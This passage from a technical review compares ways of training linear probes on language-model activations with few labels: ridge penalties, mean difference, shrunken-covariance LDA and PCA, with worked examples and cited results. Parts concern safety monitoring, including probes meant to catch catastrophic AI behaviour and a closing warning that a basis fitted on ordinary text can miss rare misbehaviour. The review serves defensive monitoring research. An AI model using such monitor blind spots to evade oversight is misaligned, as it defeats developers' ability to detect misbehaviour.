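The smaller class dominates this sum. With one positive and 1,750 negatives, r is almost exactly 1/C, and adding more negatives hardly changes it. The same sum appears in the formula for the effective number of balanced examples, so at fixed C the penalty depends on the amount of information about Δμ rather than the size of the dataset.

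The same C can also regularize by different amounts in different models or layers. If every activation doubles in length, halving the weights gives the same scores and cuts the penalty to a quarter. To keep the scores unchanged after training, λ must then be four times as large, or C a quarter as large. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so activations from later layers are often longer, and the same C can regularize strongly at an early layer and weakly at a late one.

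C may need to be far below its default of 1 for the probe to reach the mean-difference end of its path. For d = 4,096, a variance of 1 in every direction and n far below d, the strong-penalty formula gives training scores of about dC/2. At C = 0.0001 the scores are around 0.2, small enough for all examples in a class to count almost equally. At C = 1 the formula gives about 2,000, so the approximation no longer holds. A researcher who tries only values near the default will never test anything close to Δμ, unless the geometry of the data makes the probe nearly the same along the whole path.

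### RAPTOR

Gao and colleagues ran the most systematic recent test of a tuned ridge probe on language models. They developed their method, RAPTOR, for steering, which adds a concept's direction to a model's activations to change its output, so they wanted a direction that was accurate, stable and took little compute to find.

RAPTOR runs separately at each layer on the last token's activation. It standardizes every coordinate with the mean and standard deviation of the training examples. It then fits logistic regression at 100 logarithmically spaced values of C from 0.0001 to 100, keeps the value with the highest accuracy on a validation set, and refits on the training and validation examples together. Finally, it divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation to convert the direction back to the original activation space.

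The formula for RAPTOR uses the average loss, but the pseudocode sets C = 1/λ, leaving out the number of training examples, n. Anyone who copies a reported λ into the formula will apply a penalty n times too strong. The final fit keeps the same C but uses a third more examples, so the effective λ in the formula is a quarter lower than it was during tuning.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their six datasets covered film-review sentiment, facts about cities, common knowledge, counterfactual statements, hate speech and sarcasm. They used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They compared the method with Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS), which represents a concept as a distribution over directions, and xRFM, which builds on a nonlinear predictor.

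| Method | Mean best-layer accuracy | Stability, mean over layers |
|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 0.874 | 0.87 to 0.98 |
| xRFM | 0.871 | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| GCS | 0.854 | 0.93 to 0.99 |

RAPTOR was more accurate than GCS in 41 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset and tied in the other. It was more accurate than xRFM in 20, tied in 6 and less accurate in 16, so the two are about equally accurate. These comparisons use the layer with the highest test accuracy, which makes the accuracies of all three methods somewhat optimistic. RAPTOR also took less time to train than GCS or xRFM.

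For the stability column, Gao and colleagues dropped a random 20% of the training and validation examples, retuned λ, retrained from scratch, and repeated this 20 times. The score is the average absolute cosine between pairs of the resulting directions, and the ranges cover six combinations of model and dataset. Two such runs share about 80% of their examples, so even a mean difference computed from pure noise would score about 0.80. RAPTOR's directions clearly contain more than noise, but the test doesn't show how similar two probes trained on separate small samples would be.

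In a separate check, a linear classifier reached zero training error at 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer, so there was overfitting that the penalty could reduce.

The accompanying theory assumes that the activations follow a single normal distribution with equal variance in all directions. Labels are random, and the probability of a positive label is a logistic function that increases with a point's position along the true direction. As n and d grow at a fixed ratio, the signal part α and the noise part σ of the learned direction converge to values that depend only on n/d, λ and the strength of the concept. Accuracy can rise and then fall as λ grows, so a finite λ can be best even with equal variance and balanced classes.

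That is consistent with the proof that the best λ is infinite, because the two theories describe different data. Mignacco and colleagues gave each class its own cloud, so a point's position within its cloud is only noise. In the single-cloud model, many points lie near the boundary and have nearly random labels. A stronger penalty should therefore work better for concepts that split texts into two distinct groups than for concepts that vary by degree. The theory matches real activations a little less well than its median rank correlation of 0.86 suggests, because Gao and colleagues report the correlation at whichever λ made it highest in each setting.

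RAPTOR is good evidence that a tuned ridge probe can match more elaborate methods when labels are plentiful. It is weak evidence about whether to use a ridge probe or the mean difference, Δμ, because the experiments used most of each full dataset, set aside a fifth of it to choose λ, and did not include Δμ as a baseline.

### Strong fixed penalties

Some researchers fix a strong penalty for all their probes instead of tuning it. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, provide the best-documented value. Working at OpenAI, they trained probes on the residual stream of a version of ChatGPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. Experts labeled 2,610 passages by hand for harassment and violence, and the other two datasets had about 10,000 examples each. The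 probes read the last token at a layer three quarters of the way through the model, where accuracy was near its peak.

They trained the probes to convergence with scikit-learn's lbfgs solver and a ridge penalty. The best C was 0.001, which makes the penalty 1,000 times stronger than the library's default. The best value depends on the inputs. It was 0.1 for probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. Replacing the ridge penalty with one on the absolute size of the weights made no visible difference.

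Tillman and Mossing varied the number of training examples but report a single best C, 0.001. This corresponds to λ = 50 with 20 balanced examples and λ = 0.125 with the 8,000 training examples for factual questions. Their results don't show that 0.001 was best at both extremes. They describe a training set and a test set but no separate validation set, so the test examples may have influenced the choice. They also didn't try the mean difference. Their result is a reason to include values of C far below the default in any search, and perhaps to start from 0.001 on raw activations of a similar scale.

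Researchers had already used the same value, C = 0.001, in 2023. They wanted to catch an AI system attempting something catastrophic, and tested the idea on a harmless stand-in, advice about theft. They trained a probe on Llama 2 7B Chat with 43 examples of such advice and 1,000 ordinary answers. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, the probe caught all 46 examples of theft advice in the validation set. The researchers also pointed out that a strong enough penalty turns the probe into the mean difference.

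Their own probe may not have been close to that limit. They treated each token as a separate training example, with up to 64 tokens per answer, so n in scikit-learn's formula could have been as high as 67,000. At that n, C = 0.001 means λ = 0.015, compared with about 1 if each answer had supplied a single averaged activation. Reusing a value of C from another project can therefore change the penalty by a factor of more than 60 if the two projects count examples differently.

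## The case for correcting the mean difference with a shrunken covariance

LDA corrects the mean difference Δμ by multiplying it by the inverse of an estimated covariance. With few labeled examples, that estimate has no inverse, so researchers first shrink it by mixing in a multiple of the identity matrix. The corrected probe can be far more accurate than Δμ when both classes vary widely along a direction that overlaps with the concept. A ridge logistic probe also reduces the weight on high-variance directions, but without computing a covariance.

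### When both classes vary along a shared direction

Suppose two classes of equal size have means m and −m, with ‖m‖ = 4. Within each class, activations have variance 101 along a direction u and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to u. The cosine between u and m is 0.5. This could happen if, for example, a model represents text length along a direction that isn't perpendicular to the concept's.

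With unlimited labels, Δμ points exactly along m. The scores it gives to new activations from one class have variance

mᵀΣ_W m = 16 + 100 × 2² = 416

so its accuracy is Φ(16/√416), or about 78%. Without the extra variance along u, it would be over 99.99%.

LDA uses a different direction:

Σ_W⁻¹m = m − (100/101)(u·m)u

This removes 99% of m's component along u, where the noise is much larger than the concept's signal, and turns the probe by about 30°. It leaves the component orthogonal to u, which has 87% of m's length. The probe's accuracy is Φ(√(mᵀΣ_W⁻¹m)) = Φ(3.47), over 99.9%.

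More labels can't close this gap, because both figures are already calculated from exact statistics. When Δμ is estimated from 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the mean difference scores about 75%, while multiplying the same noisy Δμ by the inverse of the true covariance would give 95%.

Marks and Tegmark proposed a corrected probe for cases where a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. If the feature varies independently of truth, the difference between the class means, Δμ, still recovers the truth direction, but the feature interferes with the scores. They correct for this by scoring each activation h with Δμᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ h, which tilts the decision boundary. They note that this is the same as LDA. They recommend the correction only for new data from the same distribution as the training set, since Σ_W describes how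 features vary in that distribution.

### Why the estimated covariance has no inverse

The deviations of n training examples from their class means span at most n − 2 dimensions. The estimated variance is zero in every direction orthogonal to these, so inverting the covariance would mean dividing by zero. Δμ almost always has a component in the zero-variance directions. Along that component, all the positive training examples get one score and all the negatives get another. LDA maximizes the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, which is infinite here.

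A program can avoid the division by zero in two ways, but neither gives the LDA direction. It can use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the covariance matrix only on the directions with nonzero variance and so keeps only the part of Δμ inside the span of the deviations. Or it can add a tiny multiple of the identity to the matrix. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that as this multiple goes to zero, the direction tends to the part of Δμ outside that span.

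With 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions, ‖m‖ = 4 and variance 1 in every direction, the pseudo-inverse is about 63% accurate because it keeps only 98 dimensions and discards most of the concept with the rest. The tiny multiple of the identity keeps the other 3,998 dimensions and gives about 98% accuracy, the same as Δμ.

Noise amplification is worst when n is close to d. With 4,000 examples and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the smallest nonzero estimated variance is about 0.00014, according to random-matrix theory. A pseudo-inverse multiplies the component of Δμ in that direction by about 7,000, even though the component is mostly sampling error and new activations vary as much in that direction as in any other. Adding a tiny multiple of the identity now fails too, because only 98 dimensions lie outside the span.

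Shen and Dong (2025), in *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization*, simulated this with 200 training examples from two normally distributed classes with identity covariance. They set the distance between the means so that the best possible error was about 6.7%. The "Ledoit–Wolf" column is LDA with an automatically chosen amount of shrinkage. The last column comes from the accuracy formula for Δμ and was not part of their simulation.

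| Dimensions, d | Plain LDA error | Ledoit–Wolf LDA error | Logistic regression error, C = 1 | Mean difference error, by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.0% | 7.3% | 8.2% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 16.6% | 9.0% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| 200 | 43.5% | 11.0% | 14.1% | 10.6% |
| 500 | 31.0% | 15.5% | 17.6% | 15.1% |
| 1,000 | 37.9% | 20.6% | 21.9% | 20.2% |

Plain LDA is close to guessing when d equals n. Shrinkage greatly reduces the error, but only to about that of the mean difference. Data like this has no covariance worth correcting for, so shrinkage only removes the error added by inverting the estimated covariance.

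*High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) gives an exact formula for the same case. When Σ_W is the identity, the cosine between the learned direction and the ideal one is the product of two factors, one for the error in the means and one for the error in the covariance. With n = d and λ times the identity added to the estimated covariance, the second factor is 0.43 at λ = 0.01, 0.92 at λ = 1 and 0.996 at λ = 10. It approaches 1 only as λ goes to infinity, where the probe becomes Δμ.

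Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, proved a more extreme failure for KLPCDA, a family of seven kernel methods that project data onto a few directions before classifying it. These methods use n-by-n matrices with one row per example. When every class contributes exactly k examples, the within-class scatter matrix has only two eigenvalues, zero and 1/L, where L is the number of classes. All the information that separates the classes lies in the directions whose eigenvalue is zero, and a truncated pseudo-inverse discards those directions. One variant is then left with a matrix of zeros, and two others have no criterion for choosing between directions. Their output depends on rounding error. Changing the number of processor threads moved the accuracy of the variant with the zero matrix by up to 57 percentage points, and that of another variant by up to 12.

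A ridge term removes this degeneracy. The proof applies to the truncated versions of KLPCDA but not to LDA on activations, where the estimated variances differ and Δμ usually lies partly inside the span of the deviations.

### Adding a multiple of the identity

The standard repair adds λ to the variance in every direction before inverting:

w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

This is the family that square loss with a ridge penalty produces. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the principal directions of the training deviations, with estimated variances e₁, e₂ and so on. Multiplying the formula by λ, which leaves the direction unchanged, gives

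w ∝ Δμ − Σₖ [eₖ / (eₖ + λ)] (vₖ·Δμ) vₖ

The probe starts from Δμ and subtracts part of its component along each direction in which the training examples vary. It removes nearly all of that component when eₖ is much larger than λ, and very little when eₖ is much smaller. The subtraction vanishes as λ grows. If n is below d, then as λ goes to zero the subtraction removes all of Δμ that lies in the span of those directions. The sum has at most n − 2 terms, so a researcher with few labels doesn't need to build the full d-by-d matrix.

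Statisticians often write the same family as a weighted average. Let τ = tr(Σ_W)/d, the average within-class variance per dimension. Dividing Σ_W + λI by 1 + λ/τ gives

(1 − γ)Σ_W + γτI, with γ = λ/(λ + τ)

The estimate and the identity term have equal weight at λ = τ, and the identity term has 91% of the weight at λ = 10τ. Measuring λ in units of τ matters because activations differ so much in scale between models. Sadeghi and Becker found τ to be about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model, so λ = 0.01 would be substantial shrinkage in the first and almost none in the second.

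The next table applies the family to the example with the shared direction u, again with d = 4,096. It uses large-sample approximations and assumes the midpoint between the classes is known.

| λ/τ | Weight on the identity, γ | Accuracy, n = 100 | Accuracy, n = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | close to 0 | 91% | 70% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 91% | 89% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 99% | 83% | 90% |
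| 1,000 | 99.9% | 76% | 80% |
| infinite (Δμ) | 100% | 75% | 78% |

With 100 labeled examples, a shrunken covariance gives most of the benefit of the true covariance, because that is enough data to identify a direction u with 101 times the usual variance. Removing the part of Δμ that lies in the examples' span eliminates about 71% of its component along u but only about 2% of its component along any ordinary direction.

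A λ close to zero works well at n = 100 but badly at n = 4,000, where it amplifies noise. At λ = τ the probe does well in both columns. Plain LDA, which has no λ, would need about 4,300 labels just to match the mean difference.

With only eight labels, Δμ scores about 63%, and the correction adds at most about one percentage point, whatever the value of λ, because six independent deviations provide little information about where u lies.

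The size of λ has no deep justification here. Dobriban and Wager point out that the ridge penalty follows from Bayes' rule in regression when every feature has a small random effect, but in classification they call it merely a heuristic for coping with a badly estimated covariance. Still, in their simulations with n = d = 500 and correlated features, plain LDA failed, while a small positive λ worked well when the correlations were strong.

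They also compared two problems with the same ideal error of 1% and covariance matrices with similar ratios of largest to smallest variance. One was much harder for the ridge-corrected probe than the other. The full distribution of variances affects the result, so no rule based on τ alone can pick the best λ.

### What Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage optimizes

The Ledoit–Wolf estimator, published in 2004, chooses γ by formula and needs no validation labels. As Shen and Dong describe it, the formula minimizes the expected squared difference between the entries of the shrunken covariance and those of the true one. For normally distributed activations the ideal weight is approximately

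γ = (1 + r) / (1 + r + n(1 − r/d)), where r = tr(Σ_W)² / tr(Σ_W²)

The quantity r acts as an effective number of dimensions. It equals d when all variances are the same and falls towards 1 as one direction accounts for almost all the variance. The corresponding shrinkage λ is proportional to 1/n, so halving the number of labels doubles it.

If every direction has the same variance, γ is 1 and the probe is exactly Δμ, which is correct in that case. In the example with the shared direction, r is about 1,230. With 100 labels, γ is about 0.95, which corresponds to λ = 18τ and an accuracy of 88%, compared with the best possible 91% in that column. The accuracy falls short because Ledoit–Wolf minimizes covariance error, not classification error.

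The formula also doesn't depend on Δμ. If the concept lies along the high-variance direction, removing that component would destroy the signal, as in the earlier example where LDA did far worse than Δμ even with the exact covariance. The covariance there is almost the same as in the example with u, so Ledoit–Wolf would give almost the same λ for both. At eight labels this λ does little harm in either case, because it is around 220τ and the probe is nearly Δμ. With more labels λ falls, and the position of the concept relative to the high-variance directions matters more.

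Shen and Dong's tests on real data suggest that Ledoit–Wolf is not a safe default. The five datasets covered gene expression, voice recordings, faces and short business descriptions, but not language-model activations. Logistic regression with its default penalty beat Ledoit–Wolf LDA on three of the five. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points on two of those, lung tumours (11.1% error against 23.0%) and business descriptions (5.5% against 21.4%). Even plain LDA did better than Ledoit–Wolf LDA on the business descriptions, with 14.0% error. Ledoit–Wolf LDA won on the faces and the voice recordings.

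### Which covariance to use

Multiplying Δμ by an inverse covariance is equivalent to whitening the activations so that their covariance is the identity, taking the mean difference there, and converting the resulting direction back to the original space. Different choices of covariance give different probes.

**No whitening** gives Δμ.

**Standardizing each coordinate** divides it by its own standard deviation, sⱼ. The mean difference between standardized activations has entries Δμⱼ/sⱼ, and converting the direction back divides by sⱼ again. The result is

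wⱼ = Δμⱼ / sⱼ²

This is a diagonal discriminant, which is LDA with all covariances between different coordinates set to zero. A logistic probe trained on standardized activations, such as RAPTOR, approaches the direction of this discriminant as its penalty grows.

Standardizing requires only d variances instead of millions of covariances, but it works only if the unwanted variation lines up with the coordinates. If u is a coordinate, standardizing divides it by a variance of 101 and fixes the example completely. But if u is spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, each has a variance of about 1.02, so standardizing changes almost nothing and accuracy stays at 78%.

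Pooling the within-class deviations of both classes gives the covariance Σ_W, and correcting the mean difference with it gives LDA. Some software instead shrinks each class's covariance separately before averaging. Qu avoids this because it breaks down with two examples per class. Two examples deviate from their mean by x and −x, which both give the same matrix, xxᵀ. Ledoit–Wolf estimates sampling error from how much these matrices differ between examples. Here the matrices don't differ, so it applies no shrinkage even though this is where the covariance estimate is worst. Qu's pooled version beat a tuned logistic probe throughout on one of three text-embedding models, but not generally on the other two.

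**The total covariance** needs no labels. If a fraction π of a pool of activations is positive, then

Σ_total = Σ_W + π(1 − π) ΔμΔμᵀ

The Sherman–Morrison identity, which gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a term like the last one, leads to

Σ_total⁻¹ Δμ = Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ / (1 + π(1 − π) ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ)

The denominator is a single number, so with exact statistics the total covariance produces the LDA direction. The same holds after adding λI to both matrices. Sadeghi and Becker state the result in reverse, showing that multiplying the LDA direction by the total covariance gives back Δμ. If the two classes have different covariances, Σ_W depends on the class mix, so the unlabelled pool should have the same mix as the labelled data.

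The identity requires the true Δμ, which a researcher with 20 labels and a million unlabelled texts does not have. An estimate from few labels is mostly noise, while the total covariance contains the true difference between the classes. The correction therefore suppresses the concept as it would any other high-variance direction, and much more than it suppresses the noise. In the example with u, a Δμ estimated from 100 labels gives an accuracy of only about 56% with the exact total covariance of a balanced pool, compared with 95% with the exact within-class covariance.

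A stronger ridge helps because it can suppress u, which has a variance of about 100, while mostly preserving the concept. With λ = 50, the accuracy recovers to about 87%. Accuracy improves even more if the concept is rare in the pool. When one activation in 1,000 is positive, the last term of Σ_total almost disappears, and the accuracy is about 94% even without a ridge.

Developers looking for rare misbehaviour, like the developer Tyagi and Heimersheim consider, have plentiful negatives and could estimate the covariance from those alone. The estimate would not include variance caused by the concept, and it could draw on thousands of examples. It would be misleading only if the positives scatter very differently from the negatives.

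### Truthfulness and sentiment in three language models

Sadeghi and Becker measured how accuracy changes along the path from LDA to Δμ, using real activations from the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA questions paired with true and false answers, and sentiment with positive and negative Yelp reviews. Each probe read the last token at a layer a little under halfway through the model. They computed w for 13 values of λ between 0.001τ and 1,000τ, then measured AUROC on held-out texts for each w and for Δμ itself.

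In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probes had λ near τ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. Its lowest scores were in Gemma, 0.596 on truthfulness and 0.631 on sentiment, not far above chance. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that most of the length of Gemma's Δμ for sentiment lies along directions that don't carry the concept. This is the shared-direction problem in a real model, and it is more severe than in the worked example, where Δμ has an AUROC of about 0.87.

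The experiment also tested steering, by adding each direction to the model's activations. Stronger steering changes the target concept more but also disturbs the model's other behavior more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, measured as the average change in next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences. They measured truthfulness by how much steering raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one, and sentiment by the odds of positive versus negative words.

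| Concept and model | Best AUROC | λ/τ for best probing | λ/τ for best steering | Steering effect at λ = τ, relative to Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.960 | 1 to 3 | 316 | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | 1 | 100 to 316 | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3 to 1 | 32 | 0.64 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.981 | 3 | 32 | 0.76 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3 | 32 | 0.79 |
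| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | 1 | 10 to 32 | 1.00 |

The ranges cover every tested λ whose result was within one standard error of the best. The best directions for steering were always closer to Δμ than the best directions for probing. Even in Gemma, where Δμ barely detects either concept, adding it changed the model's answers.

Geometry explains much of this. LDA tilts the probe away from Δμ to cancel variation that the classes share. This tilt helps in reading a concept but does not move activations from one class towards the other. The probe directions had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker predicted the steering curves by assuming that only the component of a steering push along Δμ has any effect, and their prediction correctly located the best region in all six cases.

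The two optima were separate in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The separation remained when probing and steering used the same kind of text, and when activations were rotated instead of added to, in the four cases where the comparison was possible. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than Δμ, but with matched probing and steering texts this advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

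Sadeghi and Becker then transferred directions between models with linear maps fitted to neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC, while a transferred Δμ kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect. They also built a direction for "unknown" from questions that a model could or could not answer. Steering along it raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points on questions where a model gave a wrong answer consistently.

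These are the clearest detection results in favour of a shrunken covariance, but they do not come from a few-shot experiment. Sadeghi and Becker estimated the means and covariance from 2,944 labelled answers to 408 questions for truthfulness, and from 1,000 labelled reviews for sentiment. Both samples are smaller than d, so the covariance had no inverse, but they contain roughly 10 to 100 times as many labels as a researcher with tens of labels has. The best λ depends on n, so the value λ = τ and the size of the advantage over Δμ may not hold at 20 labels.

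### Harmful prompts with 100 examples

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tested covariance estimates at a smaller sample size. Their detector, HERALD, finds an LDA direction at every layer, projects a prompt's last token onto each, and uses seven numbers to summarize how the projections change across layers. A small neural network then classifies the prompt from those numbers. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The middle column is for Llama-3.1-8B.

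| Treatment of the covariance | Full training set | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inverse | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Diagonal only | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| Fixed ridge, λ = 0.01 | 86.0 | 81.7 |
| Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 79.6 |

Even with the full training set, inverting the unregularized covariance did worse than using a random direction at each layer, which scored 77.2 in the same system. Among the usable options, the full covariance with some shrinkage beat the diagonal covariance at both sample sizes.

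Mohammad and Bayazıt write that Ledoit–Wolf has a particular advantage at 100 examples, where the fixed ridge and the diagonal version underperform, but in the table the fixed ridge scores 2.1 points higher than Ledoit–Wolf at that size. If the table is right, the better covariance estimate did not make the better classifier in this case. The fixed value, λ = 0.01, may also have been a lucky one. Sadeghi and Becker measured τ at about 0.01 in a middle layer of the same Llama model, so λ may be close to τ there.

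HERALD gives only modest support for correcting the mean difference. With the full training set, LDA directions beat mean-difference directions by 0.5 to 0.8 points across three models. The classifier combines projections from every layer, which probably hides some of the difference in quality between individual directions. Mohammad and Bayazıt compared the two only at full size, so the 100-example column ranks ways of shrinking the covariance but doesn't show whether any of them beats the mean difference.

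## The case for reducing the dimension first

A covariance estimated from 100 examples has no inverse in 4,096 dimensions but usually has one in 20. Reducing the dimension before fitting therefore avoids the singular covariance that shrinkage is used to fix. It also leaves a logistic probe fewer weights with which to fit noise. The gain can be large. In the earlier example with classes 8 standard deviations apart, the mean difference computed from eight labels reached 76% accuracy in 4,096 dimensions and 99.9% in 64. But that comparison assumes the 64 dimensions contain the whole concept, which PCA, the usual way of picking dimensions, can't guarantee because it ignores the labels.

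### Fitting a probe on principal components

PCA first subtracts the average training activation, h̄, from every activation. It then finds the direction v₁ along which the centred activations vary most, the direction v₂ along which they vary most among those perpendicular to v₁, and so on. The researcher keeps the first q directions and stacks them as the columns of a d-by-q matrix V. Each activation becomes q coordinates,

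z = Vᵀ(h − h̄)

and the researcher fits a linear probe with score a·z + c to them.

Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, give the conversion back to the full space. Substituting the formula for z into the score yields

w = Va and b = c − w·h̄

The converted probe gives each activation exactly the same score as the probe trained on the PCA-reduced activations, so a monitoring system doesn't need to run PCA. The vector w has no component along any dropped direction. A researcher who standardized the coordinates before PCA must also undo that scaling, as RAPTOR does.

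### Components that make no difference

The n centred activations sum to zero, so each one is determined by the others and together they span at most n − 1 dimensions. Twenty labelled examples therefore give at most 19 components. A basis fitted on tens of examples cannot have 1,024 dimensions, the target Qu used for 4,096-dimensional inputs.

A ridge probe already lies in this span. Its weights satisfy λw = (1/n) Σ yᵢpᵢhᵢ, and the condition for the threshold makes the terms yᵢpᵢ sum to zero. Subtracting h̄ from every activation therefore changes nothing:

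w = (1/(λn)) Σ yᵢpᵢ(hᵢ − h̄)

Projecting onto the n − 1 principal components preserves every length and dot product among the centred examples, so refitting there with the same λ gives the same probe. The mean difference, Δμ, also lies in the span of these components, so it doesn't change. With 20 examples, reducing 4,096 dimensions to 19 therefore only saves computation. PCA regularizes only when it drops components along which the training examples vary.

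The reduction may have to drop many dimensions. By Cover's counting argument, a linear probe with a threshold can fit 99.9% of all possible labellings of 100 points in 64 dimensions. The share is 50% in 49 dimensions, about 0.03% in 32, and less than one in 100 billion in 16. A logistic probe trained on 100 labels therefore still needs a penalty after reduction to 64 components.

### A sharp cutoff and a gradual one

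As in the comparison with early stopping, ridge under square loss leaves each component a fraction of its unpenalized weight. Written with the component's singular value s, where s²/n is the variance of the training activations along it, the fraction is

s² / (s² + λ)

Here λ applies to a loss summed over the n examples, so it is n times the equivalent λ for an average loss. PCA followed by an unpenalized fit replaces the gradual shrinkage factor with 1 for the kept components and 0 for the rest.

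Without a penalty, the fit divides the component of the mean difference Δμ along each direction by s². The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies that component, up to an overall constant. Using Δμ itself as the probe direction would give the same factor in every row.

| s² | No penalty | Ridge, λ = 1 | PCA, dropping s² below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
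| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0 |

Both methods prevent the very large multipliers in the bottom rows. Ridge returns to the mean difference in those directions, while PCA ignores them. In the top rows, both reduce the weight on high-variance directions, as LDA does. Taking the mean difference after PCA instead would not reduce that weight.

### When the concept lies in a dropped direction

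Suppose a dataset has four activations in two dimensions, with positives at (10, 1) and (−10, 1) and negatives at (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The first coordinate might represent text length, and the second represents the concept. The variance is 100 along the first and 1 along the second, so PCA with one component keeps only the first. Both classes then have the coordinates 10 and −10, so no probe can separate them. In the full space, the difference in class means, Δμ = (0, 2), separates the classes perfectly, as does a ridge probe at any λ.

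Keeping enough components to explain 99% of the variance, a common rule, would not help. The first coordinate alone explains 99.01%.

PCA can still be worthwhile if it loses part of the concept. When activations scatter equally in all directions with standard deviation 1 and labels are few, the accuracy of Δμ depends, as before, on ‖m‖²√n/√d. Projecting onto q directions that hold a fraction f of ‖m‖² changes this to f‖m‖²√n/√q, so the projection helps when

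f > √(q/d)

For 64 directions out of 4,096, the threshold is one eighth. A random 64 would hold only 1/64 of ‖m‖², and accuracy with the same eight labels would drop from 76% to about 53%.

Reducing the dimension helps Δμ less on real activations, where variance differs between directions. Most of the noise in Δμ's scores then comes from the high-variance components, which PCA keeps. If 64 directions have variance 100 and 4,032 have variance 1, dropping the 4,032 removes less than 1% of that noise.

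That may explain why reducing the dimension made little difference when Yao and colleagues probed for rhetorical questions in posts from Twitter and Reddit. Mean-difference probes in the full space and probes on 64 components differed in AUROC by less than one percentage point across layers and models, which included Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The training sets had 3,200 and 384 questions, so the study did not test probes trained on tens of labels.

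They took the result as a reason to train their logistic and hinge-loss probes on 64 components too. The result doesn't justify this, because a trained probe can put large weights on low-variance directions that contribute almost nothing to Δμ. They also note that the 64th component explains well under 1% of the variance, but the thousands of smaller components could together explain a substantial share.

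In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained probes with different numbers of PCA components. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, with 2,048 dimensions, and the benchmark had 784 factual questions. One probe used the activation just before the answer to predict whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. Others predicted correctness or whether the question concerned events after the model's training cutoff. Each probe was a logistic regression with C = 1, fitted after standardizing the activations and applying PCA. For every target, the best layer's cross-validated accuracy varied by at most 5 percentage points as the number of components ranged from 4 to 64.

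This is reassuring about the choice between 4 and 64, but Kazei's sweep did not include the full space. Five points is also a wide range compared with the probes' leads over the best predictor based on the question text, which were 7.4 points for the refusal probe and only 2.4 for the main correctness probe.

Refusal was an easy case for PCA, since two components gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for always guessing the larger class. Even so, 16 components missed most of a sparse autoencoder direction that affects refusals. Pushing activations along this direction made the model begin its response with a typical refusal phrase on all 30 test questions it had answered wrongly. Directions within the 16 components had a cosine of at most 0.37 with it, and directions within the span of all 549 activations used for the refusal probe reached only 0.79. Adding the missing direction to the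 probe did not improve its AUROC of 0.944. A PCA probe can therefore classify well while pointing far from a direction that changes the model's behaviour.

### Fitting the basis on labelled or unlabelled text

PCA needs no labels, so the basis can come from a large collection of ordinary text even when the probe has only 20 labelled examples. The benefit is that PCA finds the directions more accurately. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, use a formula for data with variance v along one direction and variance 1 along all others. With N texts and γ = d/N, the first component captures

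(1 − γ/(v − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(v − 1))

of that direction's squared length, provided γ is below (v − 1)². Otherwise it captures essentially nothing. For d = 4,096 this gives:

| Texts used for PCA, N | Captured when v = 5 | Captured when v = 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 32% |
| 100 | 0% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 88% | over 99% |
| 100,000 | 99% | over 99% |

Tens of labelled examples are enough to roughly locate a direction along which activations vary a hundred times as much as along the others, but not one along which they vary five times as much. Unlabelled text can be used to locate both kinds of direction.

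However, a concept that is rare in ordinary text adds little variance there. With class means 8 standard deviations apart, a balanced collection has an extra variance of 16 along the concept's direction, and the formula gives a minimum of 16 texts. If one text in 1,000 is positive, the extra variance is 0.064 and the minimum is about a million. A developer looking for rare misbehaviour could therefore fit a basis that represents ordinary text very well but leaves out the misbehaviour. A labelled set with equal numbers of positives and negatives gives the concept much more influence on the basis.

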